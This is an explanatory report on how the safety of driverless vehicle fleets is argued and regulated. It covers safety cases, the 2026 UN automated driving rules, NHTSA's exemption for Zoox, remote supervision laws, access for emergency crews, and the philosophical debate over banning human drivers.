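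Correlated failure is the hardest risk to measure because miles driven do not show how much a fleet has been exposed to it. If one bad update can affect every car, a fleet that drives 200 million miles a year has been tested against that risk for only one year, however many cars it has. Human drivers would be in about 4.4 fatal crashes over that distance. Even if the fleet avoided all of them, one failure per decade that caused 44 fatal crashes would cancel the benefit. If such failures happened once a decade on average, more than a third of decades would have none, so ten years without one would not rule them out.

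## What must a safety case prove?

There is no crash record before the first driverless trip, and even a later record reveals little about a rare failure that stops every car at once. Companies and regulators therefore also use a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

A safety case is an argument that a particular system is safe in particular conditions, and its writers have to look for ways the argument could be wrong. The everyday reasons for wanting driverless cars, such as fewer drunk drivers and cheaper taxis, could all be good even if one company's cars were unsafe in one city.

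### Claims, evidence and defeaters

Suppose a robotaxi company claims that its cars will not pass a stopped school bus with its lights flashing. It argues that the software recognises such buses and refers uncertain cases to a remote worker, who gives the right answer. Its evidence might be thousands of test drives past buses and a record of the workers' earlier answers. The company also assumes that the worker can see the lights on a screen and has time to look.

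A defeater is anything that, if true, would undermine the claim, the evidence or the step from evidence to claim. One arose for this argument when a remote worker in Michigan told a Waymo in Austin that a bus was not showing active signals, however good the software tests were. A company could respond by changing the system so that the car waits whenever it detects a possible school bus, or by narrowing the claim and keeping its cars off those streets at school times.

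Safety cases developed in industries where one accident can kill many people. Britain's nuclear operators were early users. In 1988 an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people, and the public inquiry recommended that every offshore operator submit a safety case to the regulator. Inspectors with a checklist could not foresee every hazard on every platform, but an operator that had to argue that its platform was safe would have to look for them.

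A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing 14 people. An official review found that the writers of its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. They had left about 40% of the hazards unresolved, and an outside adviser had still approved the work.

### What the engineering standards add

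Carmakers already follow standards that supply parts of the argument. ISO 26262 covers faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as a steering computer that fails on a bend. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily the driver could control it. The rating determines how rigorous the design and testing must be. Makers of a driverless vehicle can't rely on the last factor and have to assume that nobody on board will correct a steering fault.

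A car can also be dangerous when nothing has broken. The Waymo cars that drove into closed freeway lanes had working sensors and brakes, but the software misread or ignored the closure. ISO 21448 covers such hazards and foreseeable misuse. Engineers following it look for situations a fault-free system handles badly, including ones nobody has thought of yet, and show that the remaining risk is acceptably low.

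UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a standard for the safety case of a vehicle that drives without human supervision. Philip Koopman led the drafting. The standard lists many topics, from sensor faults to maintenance and software updates, and a safety case must address each one or explain why it does not apply. It also calls for an independent assessment and for measurements in service that would reveal when a claim is no longer true. It sets no pass mark, so a company can follow UL 4600 thoroughly and still reach a conclusion that others reject.

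### A fragment of a safety case for losing the network

A fleet operator might claim that loss of the network does not create unreasonable risk. The claim needs support at three scales.

| Sub-claim | Evidence it needs | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| A car that loses its link drives on its own sensors until it has parked clear of traffic | Track and road trials in which engineers cut the link; logs of real dropouts | The car needs the link for something its designers overlooked |
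| If every car loses its link at once, few get stuck | A fleet simulation, checked against a live drill | The event that cuts the link also makes driving harder |
| Stuck cars do not hold up emergency vehicles | Street maps, drills with fire crews, timed removals of cars that have no link | Recovery crews depend on the same phone network |

Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one lost link in 1,000 leads to a bad outcome would take about 3,000 trials with no bad outcomes, by the same arithmetic as for deaths per mile. The trials would have to be on streets like those where links will fail. They should include slow links as well as lost ones, because a delay might cause a car to act on advice about a scene that has since changed.

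The first sub-claim could fail when police direct traffic. A British proposal for guidance on the UN rules, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), would let manufacturers use remote staff to make a vehicle comply with an officer's instructions. A car that relied on remote staff for this would be unable to obey officers directing traffic in a blackout that had also cut its connection to those staff.

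In the invented fleet of 1,000 cars, about 150 would get stuck if the link failed on an ordinary day. Twenty recovery crews, each taking half an hour per car, would clear them in just under four hours. But a blackout can cut the link and the traffic lights at the same time. If each car then needs help ten times an hour instead of twice, about 565 get stuck and the same crews need 14 hours. The safety case should use the blackout figures.

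Suppose the city has 5,000 blocks and a third of the stuck cars each close one block completely. An ambulance crossing 20 blocks would meet a closed one on about 18% of trips with 150 stuck cars, and about 54% with 565. Some could turn off in time, while others would be trapped by the traffic behind the robotaxi. The calculation does not determine how many delayed ambulances make the risk unreasonable, so somebody has to decide that and defend the decision.

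Even if all three sub-claims are true, the main claim could still be false if the sub-claims leave out a way for people to come to harm. HORIBA MIRA (2023), an engineering consultancy, lists medical emergencies and assaults on board among the harms an assessment should cover. A passenger who collapses in a safely parked car with no link cannot reach the operator's staff, so the fragment needs another sub-claim.

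The argument would not work for a platoon, whose cars could collide if one braked hard before they had spread out. A platoon operator would have to prove that the links almost never fail, or that the resulting collisions would be mild.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN forum where governments agree on technical rules for vehicles adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems at level 3 and above. The two sets have the same technical requirements but different legal effects.

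Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 treaty. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), twelve parties voted for it, including the United States, China, Canada and the European Union, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. The regulation does not bind members directly. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each member is then expected to begin its national process for adopting some or all of the text, and to give written reasons if it decides it cannot. The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, thinks the United States "almost certainly will not" copy the text into its own regulations. China is preparing a national rule based on the draft, with more detailed provisions.

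Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 treaty that the European Union, Japan and South Korea use, where an authority must approve a vehicle type before anyone can sell it. Other countries applying the regulation recognise the approval, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

Regulation 185 was not yet in force on 5 December 2026. Under a United Nations treaty notice dated 30 July 2026, the parties have until 30 January 2027 to object. If no more than a fifth of them do, the regulation counts as adopted and takes effect that day, except in countries that have objected or given notice that they will not yet apply it. In June, UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules would enter into force in about a month, which was too early for Regulation 185.

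A company seeking approval would go through several stages:

1. Auditors examine its safety management system, the procedures by which it finds and controls risks from design to retirement.
2. The company tests the vehicle in simulation, on tracks and on public roads. It must document what each simulation tool covers and where the tool stops being reliable.
3. It submits a safety case. If the vehicle crashed during road tests, draft guidance expects the company to explain the root cause and fix whatever part the ADS played.
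4. The authority assesses the case and can run tests of its own, including tests at or beyond the edge of the operational design domain.
5. Once vehicles are on the road, the company monitors them and reports serious events. Each vehicle carries a data recorder.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. A fixed test would be easier to apply, but developers could tune a car to pass it, and a few dozen test scenes cannot cover the range of situations a car meets in a city.

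Monitoring after approval needs measures that give warning before people get hurt. The European Commission tested two on recordings that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. A measure based on the distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Time to collision scored 0.832. Neither would detect a fleet about to stop all at once, because each covers only a single car and its neighbours.

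### Fallback, remote staff and blocked traffic

The UN rules distinguish driving features that rely on a person in the vehicle, as at level 3, from those that do not. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, if the person does not respond to a request to take over, the vehicle must bring itself to a mitigated risk condition, the UN's term for a minimal risk condition.

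The rules specify when a vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how it should do so or where it should stop. Under a draft explanation recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, the vehicle should be fully stopped with its parking brake on, and it could be in the lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in a parking space. A car stopped in the middle lane of Wuhan's ring road could therefore qualify. A proposal from SAE would make clear that vehicles leaving their operational design domain must aim for a safe and lawful stopping place, whether or not they have a person to fall back on.

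The draft rules required a vehicle to remain stationary after a collision unless a "road safety agent" directed it to move. That requirement would have kept the Cruise car in San Francisco from dragging the pedestrian beneath it, but it could also leave a car with a dented bumper in a live lane until the police arrive. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and automated vehicle developers in the United States, objected that emergency crews in many places take a long time to come.

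The rules contain little about remote staff. GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* counts 19 references to remote functions in the draft regulation, which defines only remote termination, the power to disable the ADS from elsewhere. Draft guidance adds that "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" both mean help given while the ADS keeps driving. In October 2026 Britain suggested considering new requirements for how a vehicle should behave when expected remote support does not come, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Expected support had failed to come in San Francisco ten months earlier.

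French law goes further. According to a guide from the French ecology ministry (2024), a decree separates the operator, who carries out remote interventions, from a supervisor, who is responsible for checking that operators follow the procedures. The supervisor's role would suit the Austin school bus case, where a person made the mistake.

The rules also forbid "unreasonable disruption" to traffic. A British proposal for the guidance explains that a vehicle may join from a ramp, slow for a traffic light or wait to turn across oncoming traffic, even though others must adjust their speed. These examples all concern one vehicle behaving normally, so they don't help an assessor judge a case where 100 vehicles stop together, each for a reason that would be acceptable on its own.

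### How good is a careful driver?

An ADS must be free of unreasonable risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. This standard is more demanding than the human benchmark in most crash studies, so outperforming the average driver does not prove that a system meets it.

Britain's law reform advisers, the Scottish Law Commission and its English counterpart, considered three standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who does not cause an at-fault accident, and safer than the average driver. Some people they consulted thought all three were too low. Parliament chose the careful and competent driver in 2024. The government is now writing principles to explain what that standard means, but its *Automated vehicles statement of safety principles consultation* does not cover handing control back to a person, which it leaves to other rules.

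The UN guidance will not define the driver precisely either. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers should explain how they apply the concept, and no single method is presumed to be better. A company could model a reference driver and compare the ADS with it in the same scenes, or specify the behaviour it expects of a careful driver.

The choice of driver model can decide whether a car passes. Suppose an ADS is travelling at 110 km/h when a van pulls in 14 metres ahead at a steady 80 km/h. A driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² needs 11 metres to avoid the van, while one who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes equally hard needs 17.5. If the ADS hits the van, it has done worse than the quicker driver but no worse than the slower one. Both reaction times are plausible for a competent, careful driver. Such a driver might also have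 seen the van drifting and slowed down early, which a model of reaction times leaves out.

### Objections and replies

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supported adopting the rules but objected that "careful driver" is not a measurable standard. Because American safety standards must be objective, it proposed using the absence of unreasonable risk instead, but "unreasonable" is no easier to measure than "careful". Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) point out that lawmakers can make such rules more concrete by setting metrics and checklists, or by defining safety and risk precisely.

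The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles suggests a target of one death per ten million hours of operation, though manufacturers may justify another measure. Showing with 95% confidence that a fleet meets this target would take about 30 million hours without a death, or four years for a thousand cars driving 20 hours a day. Nobody can therefore prove it by driving before approval, but engineers can design to the target and monitoring can check it later. The UN rules would be better with such a target, but the rest of the safety case still has value without one.

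The industry also objected to the rule that an ADS "shall not cause" collisions, because sensors can be blocked and other road users are unpredictable. The draft guidance on root causes weakens this objection because it allows for a distinction between failing to avoid a crash and causing one. A car that cannot stop for somebody who jumps in front of it has not necessarily caused the crash.

Critics also object that the company writes its own safety case from its own data. AAMVA (2026), the association of American state officials who license drivers and vehicles, asked for independent review, public summaries of safety cases and a shared international database of incidents. Consumer Reports, a non-profit consumer group, also discussed the data and reporting needed for credible oversight. The Alliance replied that a safety case contains trade secrets, and that reviewers inside the company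 should be acceptable if they are separate enough from the people they review. It also feared that lawyers would use candid safety analyses against the company in court.

The company has most of the data, so it will have to write the safety case. But an internal reviewer is paid by the company whose launch depends on the answer, and the Nimrod review showed that even an outside adviser may not push hard enough. Public summaries would help because independent engineers could look for reasons the argument might fail that the company had missed. Without seeing any source code, they could point out, for example, that a claim about the fleet assumes working traffic lights. The company's concern about lawsuits has some merit, because people who expect to be sued over every unresolved hazard have a reason not to write hazards down.

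The Alliance also argued that no government has the technical capacity to assess safety cases as deeply as the rules expect. The rules ask assessors to judge simulation tools, which takes specialised knowledge. Japan has also raised a problem with systems in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting camera images to choosing the path. Assessors can see little of how such a model reaches a decision, and investigators may be unable to find the root cause of a crash.

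Mutual recognition is a partial answer, because one thorough assessment can serve many countries. It also makes the weakest authority more important. According to GlobalAutoRegs, when Switzerland asked whether the required competence applied to authorities that only receive approvals, Britain answered that it applied only to those that grant them. A country that accepts an approval therefore relies on the skill of foreign assessors. The UN has set up workshops, running until November 2028, to help authorities apply the rules consistently. The industry would prefer regulators to audit documents after launch, which would require fewer assessors but find mistakes when the vehicles were already on the road.

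For networked transport, the most important gap is that approval covers a type of vehicle rather than a fleet. The stoppages in San Francisco and Wuhan depended on how many vehicles were in one city and on the systems that supported them. The safety management system continues after launch and companies must report serious events, but a report comes only after the stoppage. The working group listed remote assistance and connectivity among the subjects missing from the first version, but its deadline for draft amendments is January 2029. Until then, a city that wants proof of how a fleet will behave in a blackout will have to ask for it separately, for instance as a condition of letting the fleet grow.

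### What Aurora has published

Aurora, the driverless truck developer, published the outline of its safety case in 2021. The main claim is that its self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Three supporting claims are that the vehicles are safe in normal operation, when something fails, and under foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events. Two more are that the company corrects the safety problems it finds and that it is trustworthy.

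The outline is useful because it lets outsiders see what Aurora thinks it has to prove, about the organisation as well as the truck. It only partly answers the objections. There is no public number for "acceptably safe", and the outline does not include the evidence, so outsiders cannot judge how strong the support is. None of the main claims is specifically about many trucks stopping together, a problem that will matter more if the fleet grows from 200 to tens of thousands. Waymo has likewise published its method for building a safety case but not the full evidence.

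Aurora began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, after declaring its safety case complete for that route. Within weeks the truck's manufacturer, Paccar, asked it to put a person back in the driver's seat because the vehicle contained prototype parts. Aurora agreed, but said its safety case, which covered nearly 10,000 requirements and 2.7 million tests, showed the person was unnecessary. The public had no way to tell which company was right.

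## Who must be able to stop a vehicle that has no driver?

The person Aurora put back in the driver's seat had a brake pedal. When nobody is in that seat, someone else must be able to stop the vehicle. This could be the passenger, the company's remote staff, police officers and firefighters at the scene, or the regulator. Existing laws give each of them some power, but rarely the power to brake immediately.

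### How the United States is dropping the brake pedal

In the United States, the maker certifies that a car meets the federal safety standards. Regulators do not approve the car before it goes on sale, but NHTSA can investigate afterwards. In December 2025 NHTSA acknowledged that it had written those standards assuming a person would drive. The brake standard, for example, requires a foot pedal for the main brakes and a hand or foot control for the parking brake, as the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) explains.

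NHTSA is rewriting the standards one by one for vehicles without manual controls. It defines manual controls as devices that let an occupant steer or control the speed continuously. A button for asking the car to pull over is therefore not a manual control, and the changes can still apply to a car that has one.

| Equipment | Planned change for vehicles without manual controls | Status at the end of July 2026 |
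|---|---|---|
| Gear display | No longer required | Proposed in March |
| Windscreen wipers and defrosters | No longer required | Proposed in March |
| Tyre information label | May go on the left if there is no driver's side | Proposed in April |
| Brake pedal and parking-brake control | No longer required, but stopping distances stay the same | Proposed in June |
| Lighting, mirrors, controls and displays, stability control, sun visors, warning labels | No text yet | Announced as an intention |

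The proposals appear in NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), and the intentions in its *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. None of them had legal force. The agency took comments on the brake proposal until 26 August (The Brake Report, 2026). The existing standard applies until a final rule takes effect, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). NHTSA did change one rule immediately, on 31 July, through what the law firm Hunton (2026) describes as an interim final rule. Makers can now seek an exemption for vehicles they have already built.

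According to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Modernization of FMVSS No. 102* (2026), removing the gear display does not reduce safety if only the ADS can change gear. The display helps drivers avoid shifting into the wrong gear, which can make a car accelerate unexpectedly. Nobody can make that mistake in a car that only the ADS can shift. A vehicle that keeps its manual controls would still have to meet every requirement, even if it can also drive itself.

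This reasoning is weaker for the brake pedal. Besides making ordinary stops, the pedal lets a person stop a car whose software has missed something. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs* emphasises that cars will still have to stop within the same distances. A stopping-distance test shows that the brakes work once the software applies them, but it doesn't show whether the software will apply them when a child runs into the road.

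In March 2026, NHTSA began developing separate standards for how well an ADS drives, and it is funding a three-year, $5 million research consortium. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, expects the first standards by the end of the Trump administration in January 2029. The agency could therefore drop the brake pedal requirement years before it has a standard for the system that brakes instead of the driver. Until then it would rely on defect investigations and recalls, which mostly begin after something has gone wrong.

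The UN's braking and steering regulations were also written for vehicles with a driver. Regulation 185 covers the ADS, but the rest of the vehicle still has to meet the older regulations, so UN experts have been adapting them to vehicles without driver controls.

### The Zoox exemption

Without waiting for new standards, Zoox introduced a car that has no steering wheel or pedals, looks the same at both ends, and seats four people in two facing rows. The company first presented the car as meeting the federal standards. According to NHTSA's record of the case, the agency investigated, and after talks Zoox applied for an exemption instead. In August 2025 NHTSA (2025) let Zoox carry passengers as a demonstration, with no fares and at most 50 cars running until the company had reported on a full month. Zoox also had to remove or cover any statement that the cars met the federal standards.

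On 30 July 2026 NHTSA granted Zoox a commercial exemption, the first for a passenger vehicle without manual controls. The exemption covers parts of eight standards, including those on brakes, wipers, lighting and rear visibility, and runs until 31 July 2028 (NHTSA, 2026). Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles in each of the two years, and had 105 in July 2026. Carrier Management (2026) reports that Zoox cannot sell the cars to the public, must publish maps of where they operate and must keep all its remote operators in the United States. Zoox also needs state permission to charge fares, which it was still seeking from Nevada and California in July, according to Smart Cities Dive.

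The legal ground for the exemption is that the standards would prevent the sale of a car at least as safe overall as one that meets them. NHTSA could therefore weigh the missing equipment against the safety of the whole vehicle. Morrison told Reuters that the car's systems clearly exceeded what the waived rules would require, but that the agency still wanted to make sure the automated driving system would "operate appropriately".

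The exemption's conditions address that second concern. According to *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Donelson, Zoox must have trained remote assistants available at all times, keep its cars off the road in bad weather, and report monthly on events such as lane departures and traffic citations. NHTSA puts such conditions in an "operational authorization", which it can loosen as the technology improves or suspend if problems arise. Earlier exemptions fixed their terms for the life of the vehicle, which suits hardware such as a new headlamp better than software that changes every few weeks.

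These conditions apply only because Zoox needed an exemption. Waymo's current cars have steering wheels and pedals and so need no exemption, as Transport Topics' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis* notes. The largest American fleet therefore does not have to meet the conditions. NHTSA also expects that individual exemptions may become unnecessary once it has rewritten the standards. It could then no longer impose these conditions on Zoox either, unless the new standards for driving systems included similar ones. That is a good reason to finish the driving-system standards before dropping the pedal requirement, or at least to keep the conditions until those standards are ready.

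### Tesla's Cybercab

Carrier Management reported that when Zoox received its exemption, Tesla had begun producing the Cybercab, which also has no manual controls, but had not explained how it would get approval.

Tesla could apply for an exemption like Zoox's, but the law allows only 2,500 vehicles per maker a year, according to Insurance Journal (2026). That is plenty for Zoox, which has 105 robotaxis, but very few for Tesla, which wants to sell a $29,990 car in large numbers. Tesla could also wait for the new brake standard, or certify the car under the present one and explain how it complies without the required brake pedal. Zoox's experience suggests that NHTSA would not simply accept such a certificate. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has asked Congress to lift the limit on exempt vehicles, which would help Tesla far more than Zoox.

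Responsibility for a driverless car is less clear when it is privately owned. If a robotaxi blocks a fire engine, the crew can call the company that runs it, but a family that owns a Cybercab has no control room. Tesla could provide one as part of the compulsory subscription. However, NHTSA has required remote staff only as a condition of exemptions, so a car certified normally would not be subject to that requirement. Germany avoids this problem by making the vehicle's keeper responsible for arranging remote supervision, whether the keeper is a company or a private person.

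### What a passenger can still do

A Zoox passenger can ask the car to stop but cannot make it brake. Zoox's *Rider Manual* (2025), which predates paid rides, describes a "Pull Over" button on the touchscreen beside each seat. When a passenger presses it, staff confirm the request with the riders over the car's audio system. The car then pulls over when it is safe, which may not be immediately. An emergency button above the seats calls Zoox's staff, not the emergency services.

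Once the car has parked, passengers can open the kerbside doors from the touchscreen. If the screen fails and they cannot reach the staff, they can use one of two emergency handles, which let people out of a stopped car even when the network has failed. But if the car waits for staff to confirm a pull-over request, passengers in a moving car that has lost its connection may have no way to stop it.

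Suppose a Zoox car is travelling at 45 mph (72 km/h), the upper speed limit for its Las Vegas demonstration, and a passenger sees that it is not slowing for a stalled lorry. A person with a brake pedal who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² could stop in 59 metres. If staff take 15 seconds to confirm a pull-over request, the car will travel 300 metres before it starts looking for a place to stop. The pull-over button lets a passenger end a trip early, but it cannot prevent a crash.

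A brake pedal would rarely prevent a crash either. Passengers have even less reason to watch the road than the drivers who responded slowly in the takeover experiments. In a Zoox, two of the four passengers face backwards, and the car can reverse its direction of travel without turning round, so it is not obvious which seat should have the pedal. A passenger who cannot see the road would gain almost nothing from one. The American Council of the Blind supported Zoox's application in its letter to NHTSA, *Support for Zoox's petition* (2026).

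A pedal can also cause harm. A drunk or frightened passenger could stop the car in a fast lane, and a child could do it by accident. Many of the injury crashes involving Waymo's cars already happen when another vehicle hits them from behind, and needless stops would add to them. A pedal might also make a company or a regulator less careful about the software, because they could count the passenger as a safeguard.

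But some mistakes by driverless cars take much longer than two seconds. A car that drives slowly into floodwater, past a police cordon or along a coned-off lane gives its passengers time to notice and object. A pedal would work in such cases without a phone network, remote staff or the driving software.

Germany's Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, requires that people in the vehicle be able to deactivate the automated driving function at any time. The car must then bring itself to a minimal risk condition. Passenger alarms on many metros work similarly. The train continues to the next station, where staff can help, instead of stopping in the tunnel.

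A rule that lets passengers stop the car without depending on a remote worker, while the software chooses where to stop, is better for them than a pedal or a button that waits for confirmation. But the software has to be working well enough to choose a place, so the rule would not help if the car had badly misread the road. A regulator could partly address this by requiring a second, simpler system that can slow the car to a halt in its lane.

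### Remote staff in different countries

A remote worker can stop a car that a passenger cannot stop, if the link works and a worker is free to respond. Laws differ in whether they regulate the worker, the company or the number of staff.

| Place | Who supervises | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Zoox's exemption only | Trained remote assistants | Available at all times and based in the United States |
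| California | Trained remote operators | A working link with the car and its passengers |
| Germany | A technical supervisor | Able to deactivate the car and approve manoeuvres |
| Great Britain | A licensed operator | Detects problems during a trip and responds |
| China | Remote safety officers | At least one for every three vehicles |

The federal letter that allowed Zoox's demonstration in 2025 required an attentive assistant to be ready at all times to make each vehicle stop, stay stopped or pull over. Zoox could drive a car remotely only for short operations, such as recovering or repositioning it. The company also had to notify NHTSA within five business days if a car sat in a traffic lane for more than two minutes because it could not continue without help. A similar rule for Waymo would have given the regulator much of the data on the San Francisco blackout within days, whereas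 the public waited ten weeks for it.

Outside the exemptions, American companies mostly set their own standards for remote staff. After investigating them, Senator Ed Markey (2026) told NHTSA that their policies and qualifications "vary widely". NHTSA is preparing voluntary guidance on remote assistance to replace its 2017 advice. It will publish the drafts chapter by chapter and take comments for a year, according to *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment*.

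German law sets out the duties in more detail. The technical supervisor is a person, not a company, and must have technical qualifications. When the car cannot handle a situation within the traffic rules, it stops safely and proposes a manoeuvre, and the supervisor decides whether to approve it. If the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger somebody, the car must not carry it out. The supervisor does not have to watch each car continuously but must contact the passengers without delay if a car enters a minimal risk condition. These duties would have covered the remote worker who gave a Waymo the wrong answer in the Austin school bus case, but they could not have guaranteed a correct answer.

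German law also requires a car that loses its radio link to bring itself to a minimal risk condition, defined as one that protects other road users as far as possible given the traffic. This prevents the car from driving on without supervision. But if a whole city lost its network and the cars stopped in their lanes, they would block the road, much as Baidu's cars did in Wuhan. Under the German definition, stopping in a lane on a busy ring road should not qualify when the car could have parked.

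In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a vehicle that travels with nobody on board responsible for it to have a licensed operator. To get a licence, the operator must show that it is reputable, financially sound and competent. The act does not limit how many cars each worker may oversee, so a company could run a large fleet with few staff if it could show that they would cope. The government planned to have the whole system in place in the second half of 2027.

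China's transport ministry issued guidance in December 2023 that lets fully automated taxis run with remote safety officers if the local government consents and there is at least one officer for every three vehicles. Under that rule, Waymo would need 1,000 remote workers for 3,000 cars. It had about 70 at the time of the San Francisco hearing. The invented fleet needed 143 workers to get through a blackout without a queue, and it would need 334 under the Chinese rule.

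A required staff-to-car ratio is easy for an inspector to check, but it makes a company with excellent software hire as many people as one with poor software. It also doesn't help if the staff lose contact with the cars, as reportedly happened in Wuhan. China afterwards drafted a standard that would require cars to cope without remote assistance, which addresses loss of contact more directly than a stricter ratio would.

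### Police officers and firefighters

On 8 July 2026 NHTSA wrote to the developers of driverless systems about vehicles that obstruct emergency services. NHTSA (2026) had recorded several cases of cars driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, or failing to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. Morrison wrote that human drivers who get in the way can face fines or jail. The letter names no company, but Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) interpreted it as aimed at Waymo.

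Morrison called the problem a "functional insufficiency", a term engineers use for a system that falls short even though nothing in it has broken. He rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare exceptions. Later that month Zoox recalled all 105 of its cars to update their software, because the cars might not detect heavy smoke.

The loss of manual controls probably matters more to emergency crews than to passengers. Emergency workers could drive away the robotaxi that blocked an ambulance in Austin, but they could not do that with a Zoox vehicle. Zoox's *Law Enforcement Interaction Plan* (2025) says that only the company's remote operators, or its team at the scene, can switch off automated driving. A firefighter has to phone them or speak to them through the car's doors.

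If a Zoox car cannot move under its own power, a crew has to put skates under all four wheels and winch the 2,650-kilogram car onto a flatbed lorry. Crews may push it with another vehicle's bumper if no Zoox team is available. Before towing, they have to phone Zoox to check that the car is in a safe state, and they might not get through if a blackout takes down the phone network.

One solution would be a small controller that trained crews could plug into any driverless vehicle to move it at walking speed. It would need protection against theft, because a device that worked on every car in a fleet would be valuable to a criminal. Limiting it to that speed, and to cars that have already stopped, would reduce the harm a thief could do.

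California has concentrated on communication. Since July 2026 it has required companies to answer emergency crews' calls within 30 seconds. That is much shorter than the waits during the San Francisco blackout, though a quick answer does not guarantee that the car will move. Emergency officials can also send a company an electronic message that marks out an area, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. When a driverless car breaks a traffic law, police can now issue a notice to the company. Previously they could not ticket the violation in the usual way because there was no driver.

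At 40 km/h a car covers about 1.3 kilometres in two minutes, enough to leave a small emergency zone if the road is open. The order does not help a car that is already boxed in or has lost its link. It also creates a new way to disrupt a fleet, since somebody who faked an order could empty a district of robotaxis. Companies therefore need a reliable way to check who sent an order in much less than two minutes.

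A bill in Congress would apply similar rules nationwide. Representative Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, introduced the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act after NHTSA's letter. According to a Mondaq article by the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the bill would require a hotline that answers within 30 seconds and give companies two minutes to comply with orders to avoid an area. Those orders could last up to 72 hours. NHTSA would have two years to set minimum standards for how driverless vehicles behave around emergency crews, and companies that broke the rules could face civil penalties. The letter contains none of these deadlines or penalties.

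Even under the bill, crews would depend on the company, because a hotline and an electronic order both pass through its staff or servers and neither gives a firefighter direct control of the car. That is reasonable on an ordinary day, when a trained operator can move the car more safely than someone unfamiliar with it. In an earthquake, crews would need a method that works without a network.

### Stopping a whole fleet

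A regulator can stop far more vehicles than any passenger or firefighter can. The Zoox conditions include what Baker Donelson calls a "kill switch" requirement, under which all the vehicles can be ordered to stop operating if there is an imminent safety risk.

How the cars carry out such an order matters as much as the power to give it. If 2,500 cars stopped where they were, the regulator would cause a larger stoppage than the one in Wuhan. For most faults, the cars should finish their trips, take no new passengers and return to their depots. They should stop immediately only when driving on is more dangerous than blocking the road, for instance because somebody has installed malicious software. The regulator and the company should agree on both procedures in advance, because a fault dangerous enough to need the order leaves little time for discussion.

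State regulators also have this power, and California used it in November when it barred Waymo from its freeways. Duffy has asked Congress for a voluntary national pilot programme that would override state laws, to avoid what he calls a patchwork of rules. Companies have a fair point that a driverless lorry going from Texas to Arizona shouldn't need a different system in each state. But California acted within six days of Waymo's cars entering the construction zone. If Congress limits the states' power to suspend a service, NHTSA will need to be able to act at least as quickly, including against fleets that never needed an exemption.

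## Should people stop driving if machines drive better?

Regulators are working out how people can stop driverless cars. Some philosophers have asked whether governments should one day stop people from driving, if automated cars become clearly safer, cheap and easy to get. Waymo's crash record on city streets is evidence only for the safety condition.

### The case against human drivers

In *When human beings are like drunk robots*, Sparrow and Howard (2017) argue that it is wrong to sell driverless vehicles while they are more dangerous than human drivers, and wrong to drive once driverless vehicles are safer for other people on the road. A person may risk their own life, but has a much weaker right to risk anyone else's. The public tolerates the risk of ordinary driving because people need to travel, but not the added risk of drunk driving, which no trip requires. Once a safer machine could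 make the same trip, a sober driver would also be adding unnecessary risk.

The full case for a ban has three premises:

1. Machines drive more safely than people.
2. Letting people drive among the machines costs lives or road capacity.
3. The extra risk from human drivers falls on others, who have not agreed to it.

In *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, Bhargava and Berkey (2024) would support banning the sale of new human-driven cars for public roads if level 5 automated cars, which nobody has built, were as easy to get as ordinary cars, about as cheap and as useful, and less dangerous to others. They would let people keep driving existing human-driven cars for a time.

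They compare the ban with compulsory vaccination, because each person who switches to an automated car may protect others more as the share of such cars grows. They cite an estimate that automated cars would save 1,100 American lives a year if they made up 10% of cars, 9,600 at 50% and 21,700 at 90%. Each extra percentage point would save about 110 lives a year over the first 10% and about 300 between 50% and 90%.

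Müller and Gogoll (2020), in *Should Manual Driving be (Eventually) Outlawed?*, also conclude that governments should ban human-driven cars from regular traffic once automated ones are significantly safer. They argue that the risk of driving is large enough to matter, and that people accept such risks only if they get something in return. That would explain why people put up with one another's driving, since they all get to travel.

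The legal scholar Michael Dorf points out in Verdict (2016) that few cars had turn signals before the 1940s, yet nobody now claims a right to sell cars without them. The comparison is limited because a turn signal leaves the driver in charge.

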